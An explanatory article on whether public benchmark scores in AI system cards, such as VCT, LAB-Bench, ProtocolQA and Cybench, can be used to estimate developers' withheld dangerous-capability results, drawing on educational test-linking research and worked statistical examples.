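# Public benchmarks in AI system cards as a guide to private evaluation results

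## What system cards report about dangerous capabilities

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes alongside a new model. It describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and which safeguards the developer added. Google calls this document a "model card". Cards are now long and varied enough that researchers study them. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares how transparent and checkable the cards of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, has more than 200 pages and covers subjects from coding to the model's own welfare.

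Part of a system card covers dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. Developers test for these capabilities with public benchmarks and private evaluations. A public benchmark has a published design and scoring method, and scores are usually available for many models. Only the developer or its contractors can run a private evaluation, so outsiders know it only from the developer's description. Because both appear in the same document, an outsider might try to use public scores to estimate private results. If a model with no published private results matches the public scores of a model that has them, its private results might match too. Whether this works depends first on what the cards contain.

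System cards can change after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026, and the card's change log lists revisions on three later dates that month. One of them corrected scores on a medical benchmark after a misconfigured run. Developers may also report findings in more than one document. Anthropic publishes a card with each release and, on a separate schedule, a risk report that covers all its models together. Google DeepMind published its safety-framework findings on Gemini 3 Pro in a separate report. A private result may therefore be in the second document instead of the system card.

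### Threshold determinations

A threshold determination is a developer's stated judgement on whether a model has reached a danger level defined in its safety framework. Anthropic has two such levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model has reached CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy known types of weapons. A model has reached CB-2 if it can replace the few world-class specialists that a project to develop novel weapons would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it does not cross CB-2.

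OpenAI's framework has levels named High and Critical. For cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rated the two models it released in November 2026 as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra as High for AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind uses the term "critical capability level" for a level at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and it sets an early-warning line below that level. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' published terms, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the warning line for cyber capability but not the critical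 level.

Each company wrote its own definitions, so "High" at one and "CB-1" at another cover similar capabilities but are not equivalent. Deciding whether a model has reached a level is also a judgement, sometimes a fairly loose one. Anthropic admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. It had treated earlier models as having passed, as a precaution, and Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than they were. Anthropic also explains that once the safeguards for a level are in place, it may spend less time on whether a given model has crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the successor model falls short of CB-2 but complained that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have changed the verdict.

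### Why cards mix public and private tests

Public benchmarks are useful because they let a developer compare its model with a rival's. A score means little alone, and a comparison requires results from both models on the same test. Anthropic generally takes its figures for other companies' models from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards, which it could not do with a test that nobody else runs.

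But test questions published on the open web can end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill. A private test can avoid this. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of Bio-Probe, an in-house test. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results for it from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so no model could have read the answers in a journal. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

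Developers can also withhold results for safety reasons. OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to elicit non-public, sensitive ideas about biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its usual refusals. OpenAI published the experts' overall conclusion that the model is weak at inventing such threats, but withheld the specific findings because they could be harmful. Readers of the card therefore can't check the evidence for that conclusion, though it is hard to see how OpenAI could have avoided this.

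Question-and-answer tests cannot measure every ability. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Independent experts graded the results. Exercises like this probably come closer to the danger that CB-2 describes, but they are slow and expensive, and outsiders cannot repeat them.

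### Four public benchmarks

Four public tests come up again and again in discussions of this kind, three in biology and one in computer security.

LAB-Bench comes from FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, which released it in 2024. It has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions in eight groups, on the ordinary skills of a biology researcher: reading figures and tables, finding facts in papers and databases, handling DNA sequences, planning a cloning experiment. A harmless item might show a short stretch of DNA and ask what share of its letters are G or C. Every question also lets the model decline for lack of information, and for that reason FutureHouse reports three numbers. Coverage is the share of questions that the model attempts. Precision is the share of attempted questions that it gets right, and accuracy is the share of all questions that it gets right,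 so that

accuracy = precision × coverage.

A model that often declines to answer can have high precision but low accuracy, so anyone comparing two LAB-Bench figures has to check that both use the same metric.

ProtocolQA is one of the eight groups, with 108 questions in the public release. Each question is based on a published laboratory protocol in which a step has been changed or deleted. The question describes the disappointing result and asks which change would fix it. For example, if a protocol for cleaning up DNA is missing its drying step, leftover alcohol spoils the next reaction, and the correct answer is to restore that step. The original test is multiple choice, but OpenAI uses an open-ended version in which the model has to write its own answer.

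The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and other partners created the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and published it in 2025. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page on a site that tracks AI capabilities, describes the typical item as an experimental scenario, often with an image, and a question about what went wrong or what to do next. A mild example would be a photograph of a culture dish in which the layer of cells has come loose, with several statements about the likely cause. The model gets credit only if it marks every true statement and no false one, so guessing earns very little. The questions test know-how that competent laboratory workers have and that a web search rarely turns up.

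Cybench is a cybersecurity benchmark that researchers at Stanford University released in 2024. Its 40 tasks come from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which security specialists search for a secret string of text (the flag) in a deliberately flawed program or file. The model works as an agent. It receives a description and some files, runs commands on an isolated computer, reads the output and tries again. In an easy task, it might recover a message from a badly encrypted file. The headline score is the share of tasks in which the model submits the right flag. Human teams had already competed on the same tasks, so the researchers ranked difficulty by the fastest team's time, which ranged from a few minutes to about a day.

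### Degrees of openness

The public benchmarks in this list vary in how open they are. Cybench's tasks, the code that runs them and the solutions are all on the web, so anyone with access to a model can repeat a developer's run. LAB-Bench is nearly as open, but FutureHouse withheld about a fifth of the questions so that it could check for contamination later.

VCT is a gated benchmark. Anyone can read the paper that explains how its makers wrote, reviewed and scored the questions and how human experts performed, and SecureBio keeps current scores for many models on a public dashboard. Only approved testers, including the laboratories, can see the questions, partly to prevent contamination and partly because good answers could help people who want to cause harm. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted by TakeoverBench, VCT is "shared across major labs via the Frontier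 Model Forum", an industry body that several leading developers set up to cooperate on safety. Because rival companies can run the same test, a VCT score in a card is a better basis for comparison than a score from any in-house test, though the public cannot rerun it.

Tests that a third party runs itself are further removed from the developer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such case. The non-profit received the model three weeks before release and tested it on VCT, a revised edition of VCT, three other sets of knowledge questions and two longer agent tasks, one of which involves rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. SecureBio took OpenAI's advice on how to get the model to perform at its best, but kept control of the method and published the findings under its own name. Outsiders cannot repeat this work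 either, but they do have an account of it from someone other than the developer.

In-house tests such as Bio-Probe are at the closed end. The boundary is unclear, though, because one party may write a test and another may run it. Anthropic ran a SecureBio test in which the model designs DNA fragments to evade DNA suppliers' screening systems, and it worked with Dyno Therapeutics on two tests of biological sequence modelling. In one of these, the model predicts which altered shells of AAV, a virus common in gene therapy, will still package DNA. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-sciences model, has a heading with almost the same name as that test. This is weak evidence that both companies used the same test. If they did, a nominally private evaluation already provides a way to compare their models.

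### Which developer reports what

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes evaluations as of mid-2025, when Anthropic's biology tests for Claude Opus 4 included both VCT and part of LAB-Bench. The table sets that older list beside recent documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's recent row describes the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one release before the current 5.2 models. OpenAI's two rows cover the GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum of 30 October and the GPT-6.2 models of 17 November.

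| Model and source | Public or gated benchmarks in biology | Other biology tests, mostly private |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | VCT; part of LAB-Bench | Trial of help with acquiring bioweapons; expert red-teaming; long virology tasks; weapons knowledge questions; DNA screening evasion; creative biology; short computational biology tasks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 (Anthropic) | VCT | Expert and non-expert red-teaming; tabletop exercise; long virology tasks; DNA screening evasion; RNA modelling and design; AAV shell prediction |
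| GPT-Rosalind-6, October 2026 (OpenAI) | ProtocolQA, open-ended; a multi-select virology troubleshooting test | TroubleshootingBench; biorisk knowledge; AAV shell prediction; protein function prediction; coronavirus cell-entry screen; phage–plasmid co-evolution |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 (Turner; SecureBio) | VCT and its revised edition, in SecureBio's separate report | Bio-Probe; EUREKA-Bench; simulated laboratory automation; expert elicitation of novel threats |

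Of the four named tests, VCT has lasted best. Anthropic still reports it, and SecureBio ran it on OpenAI's newest model. The virology test in the GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum also appears to be related to VCT, since earlier OpenAI cards credited SecureBio with the questions in a similar test. OpenAI still uses a rewritten version of ProtocolQA. Anthropic no longer includes LAB-Bench in its chemical and biological risk tests. The cyber chapter of Anthropic's September card omits Cybench and reports capability on four other tests, including one built on the Firefox browser. Recent models solve nearly all of the Cybench tasks, so it no longer separates them.

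The results in the private column do not carry equal weight, and an outsider who predicted all of them would have predicted several that do not affect any decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists its biology tests under separate headings for the High level, the Critical level, and "additional informational assessments". OpenAI describes Bio-Probe as exploratory, along with EUREKA-Bench, which tests whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology. OpenAI has not yet settled what result would be worrying in the laboratory simulation run by the firm Sequitur Research. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA screening test because it doubts that a good score means a design would work biologically.

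### Models whose results outsiders cannot see

A model is undisclosed if outsiders cannot see its private results or threshold determination, whether or not it has been released. This definition covers some quite different situations.

Some models are released with no published determination about dangerous capabilities. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025 without a system card, and Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that none had yet appeared, a week after a spokesperson had described one as forthcoming. The spokesperson also said that Google had tested the model before release, so results existed that outsiders could not see. DeepSeek may have run no such tests on R1, since the Future of Life Institute lists no biological or chemical capability tests for it. If the company ran none, there is no hidden result for a public score to predict, but an outsider could still estimate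 how the model would have done on somebody else's private test.

Other models have thin cards, which give a verdict or a few general assurances but little of the evidence. The card Google published for Gemini 2.5 Pro later that April was a few pages long, and outside experts complained that they could not judge the model's risks from it. Models with thin cards are perhaps the most natural ones for which to estimate private results from public scores, because anyone can test the model and the developer has made at least some statement that the estimate could contradict.

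Models that a developer never releases are the hardest to assess because the public cannot test them, but results for unreleased models are sometimes published. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, although Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos* that the company was not at first offering the model to the public. SecureBio published results for an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its biological safeguards removed. Without a card or an outside tester's report, the public learns almost nothing about an internal model. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it is "deploying externally" that meets the High level for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model reached that level earlier.

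## The argument from a public score to a withheld result

Suppose Developer A publishes two scores for each of its models, one on a public benchmark and one on a private evaluation. For Model B, which comes from a different developer, an outsider can find only the public benchmark score. The outsider looks up how A's models with similar public scores did on the private evaluation and concludes that B would probably have done about as well. If A treats such a result as a sign that a model has reached a danger level, the outsider may also conclude that B has reached it.

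In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) judged OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to be about equally capable. Anthropic had tested how much Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, but Ho and Berg could not tell how o4-mini would have done in the same trial. Estimating the result from public scores is appealing because it would have filled this gap.

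### The five premises

The argument needs five premises:

1. **Same test.** The public scores of B and of A's models come from the same test, with the same questions, answer format and scoring rule.
2. **Same conditions.** The testers used comparable elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, reasoning effort, number of attempts and token budget with which they drew out each model's best performance.
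3. **Same model.** The version of B that took the public test is the version that the conclusion is about, and the same version of each of A's models took both tests.
4. **Public score predicts private result.** Among A's models, the two scores are related closely enough for an outsider to estimate one from the other, and B follows the same relation.
5. **Private result settles the threshold.** The result on the private evaluation determines, or nearly determines, whether a model has reached the danger level.

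The first three premises concern things that any evaluation has to specify. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes among these the task, the exact system (its name, version and any fine-tuning) and operating conditions such as settings, tools and computing budget. If two public scores differ on any of these, they may not be comparable. The public-to-private premise then connects results on one test to results on another, and the threshold premise is needed to turn a score into a verdict. An outsider who only wants to estimate B's private score doesn't need the threshold premise.

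If two developers used different prompts on an open benchmark, anyone with access to both models can repair the comparison by rerunning the benchmark with one set of prompts. But rerunning a public test is not enough to show whether it predicts a private one, because that also requires results from the private test.

The argument also needs all five premises to be true at once. Someone who is 90% confident in each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 59% confident that all five are true. If one were false, B's real result might still match the estimate, but only by luck.

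### The case for making the inference

Ho and Berg looked at the biological risk evaluations of eight AI developers. Benchmarks, by which they meant closed questions that a computer can mark, made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They argued that benchmarks are the only evaluations that are easy to compare numerically over time or across laboratories. Benchmarks are also easier to interpret, because readers can usually see sample questions. Anthropic had not published the marking scheme for its acquisition trial, and Ho and Berg could not even work out the range of possible scores.

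For many models there was little other evidence. Four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released nothing to show whether they had run biological risk evaluations. Independent testers filled some of the gap, and the research organisation RAND had covered more than 30 models across its studies, but such testers published less often and sometimes withheld the models' names. An outsider who does not reason from public scores may therefore have no estimate for some models. This is probably the best reason to attempt the inference, though it justifies a rough estimate better than a confident one.

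An outsider also has better grounds for placing B near the bottom of the scale than near the top. Ho and Berg regard a poor score on the public biology benchmarks as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but they find a high score hard to interpret. This difference helps less each year because leading models rarely score low. Two of the three most common biology benchmarks were already largely saturated by June 2025.

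Ho and Berg do not make the whole inference, and they doubt that good answers to multiple-choice questions prove a model would help an attacker. A version of the reasoning has nevertheless entered regulation through the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign the code normally have to bring in independent evaluators. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can claim an exemption by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, and comparable benchmark performance is part of the test. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a summary on a website about the EU's AI law, describes a similar exemption from publishing summaries of model reports. These exemptions could therefore increase the number of models whose private results outsiders cannot see.

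The European rule gives outsiders only limited support, however. A company that claims the exemption knows how it trained its model and can run more tests on it, whereas the outsider in the five-premise argument has little more than a published score.

### OpenAI's warning about earlier cards

Developers are wary of comparing scores across documents. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists the new model's scores beside those of a few earlier models and warns that scores from previous cards outside the table "should generally not be considered directly comparable". The company explains that its policies, graders, datasets and other measurement details change over time.

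The warning appears in a chapter on how safely the model responds to difficult requests. Applying it to biology benchmarks would be a stretch, as some of them have fixed questions and answer keys. But part of the explanation applies to OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, which has written answers that need grading, so a change of grader could change the scores.

The same card also includes a more widely applicable note that the comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the figures OpenAI published at launch. Two OpenAI cards could therefore give different scores for the same model.

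If this can happen within one company, an outsider comparing cards from two companies has more reason to be careful. OpenAI's solution is to put old and new models in the same table. Outsiders can do the same for an open benchmark if both models are still available, but not for a private evaluation.

### Equating, concordance and projection

Educational testers have worked on a similar problem for more than a century, because schools and colleges often need to compare people who sat different exams. They call this linking. *A Framework and History for Score Linking* defines a link as a transformation from a score on one test to a score on another. Holland, a statistician, wrote the paper and developed its framework with Neil Dorans, building on earlier work by Michael Kolen, Robert Brennan and others. Three kinds of link matter here, and they differ in how strict their requirements for the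 tests are.

Equating is the strictest. Testing companies use it for different editions of one exam, so that a candidate who happens to sit a harder edition does not lose marks for it. After equating, anyone can use the two scores interchangeably. Holland lists five requirements:

- The tests measure the same ability.
- They are equally reliable, so that chance affects both to the same degree.
- The conversion from the first test to the second is the exact reverse of the conversion from the second to the first.
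- A candidate has no reason to prefer one test to the other.
- The conversion comes out the same whichever group of candidates the statisticians use to calculate it.

Kolen stresses that testers must also give both tests under the same conditions.

A concordance links scores on two exams that measure similar things, with similar difficulty and reliability, but differ in design. The standard example is the pair of American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. Statisticians usually take a large group who sat both and match scores by rank, so that an SAT score higher than 70% of the group's SAT scores corresponds to an ACT score higher than 70% of its ACT scores. One such study used more than 100,000 people. Even with a group that large, the result depends on who is in it. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, reports that one SAT–ACT concordance differed between men and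 women, largely because mathematics made up half of the SAT total but only a quarter of the ACT total.

Projection is a prediction of one score from another. It does not require the tests to measure the same thing, but it does require a group of people who took both. For a person from group P with a score of x on the first test, X, the best estimate of the score on the second test, Y, is the average Y among members of P who also scored x:

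predicted Y = E(Y | X = x, P).

Holland calls this "predicting" and uses "projecting" only for whole distributions of scores, but the National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) uses projection for both. The formula is specific to group P. Applying the prediction to someone from another group, Q, requires assuming that people with the same X score have the same distribution of Y scores in both groups. Holland notes that predictions are less likely to be accurate for people very different from those who supplied the data.

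Projected scores also bunch towards the average. The National Research Council points out that they have a smaller standard deviation than the real scores on the second test. This is a problem for an outsider interested in danger levels, because if a cut-off lies well above the average, projection will tend to put fewer models past it than the real scores would.

The system-card case does not qualify for equating, because a set of virology questions and a trial of bioweapon planning measure different things, and there is no reason to expect them to be equally reliable. It almost certainly does not qualify for a concordance either, because a concordance needs two similar tests and a large group that took both. Outsiders usually cannot see enough of a private evaluation to judge how similar it is to a public one.

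Projection is the remaining method, but it also fits poorly. Developer A did run both tests on its models, but there may be only a handful of them. The series of paired scores also ends when A drops the public benchmark, as Anthropic dropped LAB-Bench from its chemical and biological risk tests. Most importantly, B is not one of A's models. Moses quotes an older description of projections as "precarious" and explains that they can go wrong when users apply them to unrepresentative groups or over time. Both problems arise when an outsider applies a projection to a rival company's newest model.

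If B's developer publishes its own private evaluation, the public benchmark could instead serve as an anchor test, a test shared by two groups that otherwise took different ones. This design is common in equating, but the National Research Council warns that it causes serious difficulties when the main tests differ. Nobody takes both main tests, so nobody can directly check how closely they agree. The anchor should also have the same content as the tests it connects, but a public biology quiz and two laboratories' private trials are unlikely to share the same content.

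### Two American studies from 1999

The closest precedent comes from the political argument over President Clinton's 1997 proposal for voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. Opponents suggested that new tests might be unnecessary because statisticians could link the ones states already used. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, whether scores from existing state and commercial tests could be put on one scale. It also asked about linking them to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what pupils know.

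*Uncommon Measures* concluded that it was not feasible to put the full range of tests on a single scale, or to report individual pupils' results on the NAEP scale. It also found that linking a smaller set of tests was not much easier unless the tests were very similar. A link's usefulness depended on the tests' content, format and margins of error, on what people used the results for, and on what happened to pupils or schools that did badly.

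Some of the earlier attempts the committee could draw on had partly worked. In North Carolina, researchers gave 2,824 pupils questions from both the state mathematics test and NAEP. Their projection predicted the statewide average well, but they had to adjust it by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups, so it was unsuitable for predicting one pupil's score. A study of four states found that the 95% confidence interval around a linked score was almost two standard deviations wide, or nearly 30 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15.

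Links also went out of date. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP. The committee attributed this to teachers fitting their lessons to the state test, which had consequences, and having no reason to do the same for NAEP. A link made in the early years would then overestimate later pupils' NAEP scores.

Differences in motivation could make even a precise link between two tests unreliable. In one study, 8,239 applicants to the US armed forces took both the military entrance test and a NAEP survey. The statistical fit was very good, but the applicants knew that nothing depended on the NAEP survey, so they may not have tried as hard on it.

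Congress next asked about a cheaper method, in which states would place some questions from NAEP or another national test inside their own tests. The National Research Council's *Embedding Questions* (1999) concluded that this would not produce valid national scores for individual pupils as long as the tests, or how they were given, differed substantially. A few borrowed questions make an unreliable test and may not represent the full test they came from. Pupils may also answer the same question differently depending on the surrounding questions, the time of year, how the supervisors behave and how much the result matters to them. These errors could favour some groups over others.

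The committee said that scores would be comparable if every state gave the entire national test under the same standard conditions. It also thought, tentatively, that shared questions might show whether a state's pass mark was about as demanding as a national one, but it remained unsure whether those questions could give valid averages for schools or states.

Later work has not overturned these conclusions. The National Academy of Education's *Comparability Across Different Assessment Systems* (2020) found that the central difficulties of comparing scores across tests remained. As Moses recounts, Moses and Dorans showed in 2021 that links between districts' average scores on two tests could differ from state to state even when the two sets of averages correlated at 0.98, a figure that would impress most people who compare AI benchmarks.

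Much of this applies to system cards. AI developers are like the states, each with its own tests, and a public benchmark is like the shared questions. The outsider wants a result for one particular model, which is like the individual scores that the committees thought hardest to obtain. Differences in elicitation are like differences in supervision and motivation. Developers may also do something similar to teaching to the test, since they compete on public benchmarks and may train their models in ways that raise those scores faster than private ones.

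In some respects the outsider is better placed than the states were. Developers often run a whole benchmark where the states would have used a few questions, and fatigue doesn't affect a model's score on a long test. With an open benchmark, an independent tester can also follow the committee's advice and give every available model the full test under the same conditions.

But the analogy fails when we try to estimate private scores from public ones. In the American proposal, the shared questions came from the test whose score the states wanted to estimate, whereas a public benchmark is not normally part of the private evaluation. The American researchers could also read the tests they were linking and recruit thousands of pupils to take both. An outsider has only a short description of the private test and a few models from one company, often built on one another. So the outsider can do better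 than the states at obtaining comparable public scores, but will probably do worse at using them to estimate private scores.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Developer A has published results for two models, and B has only a public score.

| Model | Public benchmark | Private evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A's first model | 40 | 30 |
| A's second model | 60 | 50 |
| B | 50 | projected: 40 |

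A's second model scored 20 points higher than its first on both tests. The straight line through the two results is therefore

private score = public score − 10,

and B's public score of 50 projects to a private score of 40. Suppose that A's cut-off score on the private evaluation is 45. B appears to fall short of it by 5 points.

Now suppose B's testers had allowed it more attempts and its public score had been 57. The projection would be 47, and B would appear to have passed the cut-off, although the model is the same. Any shift of more than 5 points would have the same effect, and real shifts can be this large. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% on SecureBio's virology questions, or 63.11% when refusals count as correct answers.

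The outsider cannot tell from two models how far to trust the figure of 40. A straight line always passes exactly through two points, so the perfect fit is no evidence of how well the public test predicts the private one. It also leaves no misses from which to estimate the usual size of a miss. The standard formula divides the sum of the squared misses by the number of models minus two, which here is zero divided by zero.

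Suppose a third model from Developer A scores 50 on the public benchmark and 48 on the private evaluation. The best-fitting line now misses all three models by a few points and predicts a private score of about 43 for B at its original public score of 50. The standard error of that prediction is about 7.5 points. With only three models, the usual 95% prediction interval runs from about −53 to 138, which is wider than a scale from 0 to 100. If ten models showed the same scatter, the interval near the middle of their range would still extend about 16 points either way, too wide to tell 43 from 45.

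*Uncommon Measures* recommends deciding in advance how accurate a link has to be. An outsider who projects B to be 40 and wants to be 95% sure that the true value is below 45 needs a standard error of about 3 points, if the errors are normally distributed. A composite measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, might make the public score steadier, but it would not increase the number of models with published private results.

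Including more of A's models would not fix every problem with the projection. *Coming to Terms*, part of an interim report by the National Research Council, distinguishes the accuracy of a link, which improves with the number of test takers, from its consistency across groups of test takers. Suppose that B's developer had trained heavily on questions like those in the public benchmark, so that its models typically score 20 points lower on the private evaluation, while A's score 10 points lower. B's true private score would then be 30, but the projection would still be 40 even if developer A released a hundred more models.

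## Whether two cards used the same test

The argument from a public score to a private result starts with two scores on the same test. A shared benchmark name does not guarantee this, because a developer can change the questions, the answer format, the grader or the software that runs the test and still keep the name. For example, in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported their biology and chemistry tests in spring 2025, and found some version of VCT in all three cards. The table shows OpenAI's result from that spring beside four later ones, including one from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

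| Model and date of card | Version of VCT | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | Early question set; choose one answer | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Choose every true statement | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 350 questions; choose every true statement | 55.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Updated software; choose every true statement | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 322 questions; choose every true statement | 55.8% |

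Astra's score here is the one without OpenAI's adjustment for refusals. The middle column suggests that o3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5.1 on virology because it took an easier test. o3 is unlikely to be better at virology, since Mythos 5.1 came out more than sixteen months later.

### Answer format

OpenAI gave o3 a version of VCT with a single answer to choose, whereas the standard format requires the model to mark every true statement. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so the newer model seemed no better. SecureBio later ran both models in its preferred format, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI had not ignored the makers' advice.

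A little arithmetic helps to explain how the easier format could hide the gap. Suppose that a question has five statements, and that o1 judges any one of them correctly 81% of the time and o3 85% of the time. (These rates are invented, and the sum assumes that errors on different statements are independent.) The chance of judging all five correctly is then

0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35 for o1, and 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44 for o3.

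A lead of four points on single statements becomes a lead of nine on whole questions. Errors do not multiply this way in the single-answer format, because the model gets the question right if it ranks the right option above the others, even if it is confused about the rest.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may also have been close to saturation. A ceiling of 59% would be strangely low, though ambiguous questions might explain it. Chance could have contributed too. On a test of this length, the difference between two models' scores has a 95% margin of error of roughly 7 points, so o3 could have been several points better on the single-answer version and still have tied. Other conditions also differed, because OpenAI used an early question set and SecureBio ran its own tests. The format is probably the main cause, but nobody can determine its exact effect from these four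 scores.

Between the two versions, o1's score fell 24 points and o3's fell 15, so no fixed deduction would convert a score on one version into a score on the other. An outsider who knew only that both models had scored 59% could not have told which of them would score 35% on the harder version.

The human comparison also depends on the format. The virologists who averaged 22.1% on VCT had to choose every true statement. Their average is a fair comparison for Mythos 5.1, but it makes a single-answer score look more impressive than it is. Google DeepMind also used the single-answer version for Gemini 2.5 Pro, without giving a human score. When Reed and colleagues added a human score to Google's chart, they warned readers that the experts had taken the harder version.

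OpenAI made the opposite change to ProtocolQA, converting its 108 multiple-choice questions to written-answer questions, which it considers harder and more realistic. The model has to work out how to fix the failed experiment instead of recognising the correct fix in a list. Reed and colleagues praise OpenAI for explaining this change clearly, which it had not done for VCT.

Anthropic and OpenAI used different versions of ProtocolQA. Anthropic reported 90.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the multiple-choice version in November 2025, and OpenAI reported 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra on the written version ten months later. Treating these as scores on one test would imply that Astra has less than half the older model's skill at fixing protocols. But Astra leads by eight points on VCT, where both models had to choose every true statement.

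Guessing can explain only a little of the ProtocolQA gap. With four options per question, a model that knew 88% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 91%, a gain of 3 points. Seeing the right answer among the options probably raises scores much more.

OpenAI's cut-off score applies only to the written version. Nineteen scientists with doctorates took that version, and OpenAI uses their 80th percentile, 54%, as its sign of notable capability. Comparing Opus 4.5's 90.7% with that figure is meaningless, and would lead an outsider to conclude that Anthropic's model had easily passed OpenAI's cut-off while OpenAI's own later model fell short. OpenAI's written scores can still be usefully compared with each other. GPT-5.6 Sol got 43.5%, which differs from Astra's score by two or three questions.

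### Question sets

Two cards that use the same format may still use different questions. OpenAI tested o3, and Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, on an early version of VCT that differed slightly from the final one. In its more recent cards, OpenAI described its virology test as having 350 questions in July 2026 and 322 in September, though the descriptions were otherwise almost identical. It may have removed 28 questions or corrected the count. If it removed them, a model that scored 55.5% on the longer set could score as low as 52% or as high as 60% on the shorter one, but its score would barely change if the removed questions were of ordinary difficulty.

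"LAB-Bench" is an even less specific label, because developers choose which of its eight groups of questions to run. In the spring 2025 cards, Google DeepMind used the three groups on protocols, cloning and DNA sequences. Anthropic used those three and one on reading figures, while OpenAI used only its rewritten version of ProtocolQA. The choice affects the average score. Opus 4.5 averages 80% across Anthropic's four groups, but 84% without the figure questions, its weakest group.

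*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, has more than 1,900 tasks, which mostly test the same skills as the original in more realistic settings. ProtocolQA2 has 125 tasks and uses longer protocols, some of them unpublished. The model has to name the error that would explain a bad result, and in some tasks it has to find it in a PDF of the protocol. ProtocolQA2 and most of the other groups no longer use multiple choice, and there are new groups on patents, clinical trials and the quality of sources.

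Laurent and colleagues ran the same models on both editions, and accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower on the new one. As with VCT, the drop varied too much to convert scores from one edition to the other by subtracting a fixed number. A reader who misses the "2" in the new edition's name could take a lower score on the harder test as a sign of a much weaker model.

In the new edition, each question about a figure also comes in three forms, in which the model receives the image alone, the whole paper, or neither. In the third form, the model has to find the paper itself. Scores fall from each form to the next, so a score for "LABBench2 FigQA2" is hard to interpret unless the developer states which form it used.

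Cybench is a simpler case, since its 40 tasks have not changed. Princeton's *Cybench Leaderboard*, which compares AI agents on the benchmark, describes all 40, but Anthropic has run fewer. It ran 39 when it tested Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 35 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It blamed its infrastructure both times, along with a lack of time in November, and did not identify the missing tasks in either Cybench entry.

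Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks in every attempt, but that does not show how it would have done on the other five. The effect is easier to see for Opus 4.5, whose success rate Anthropic originally gave as 82%. *Cybench*, a web page that transcribes the chart in the April card, gives 89% for the same model.

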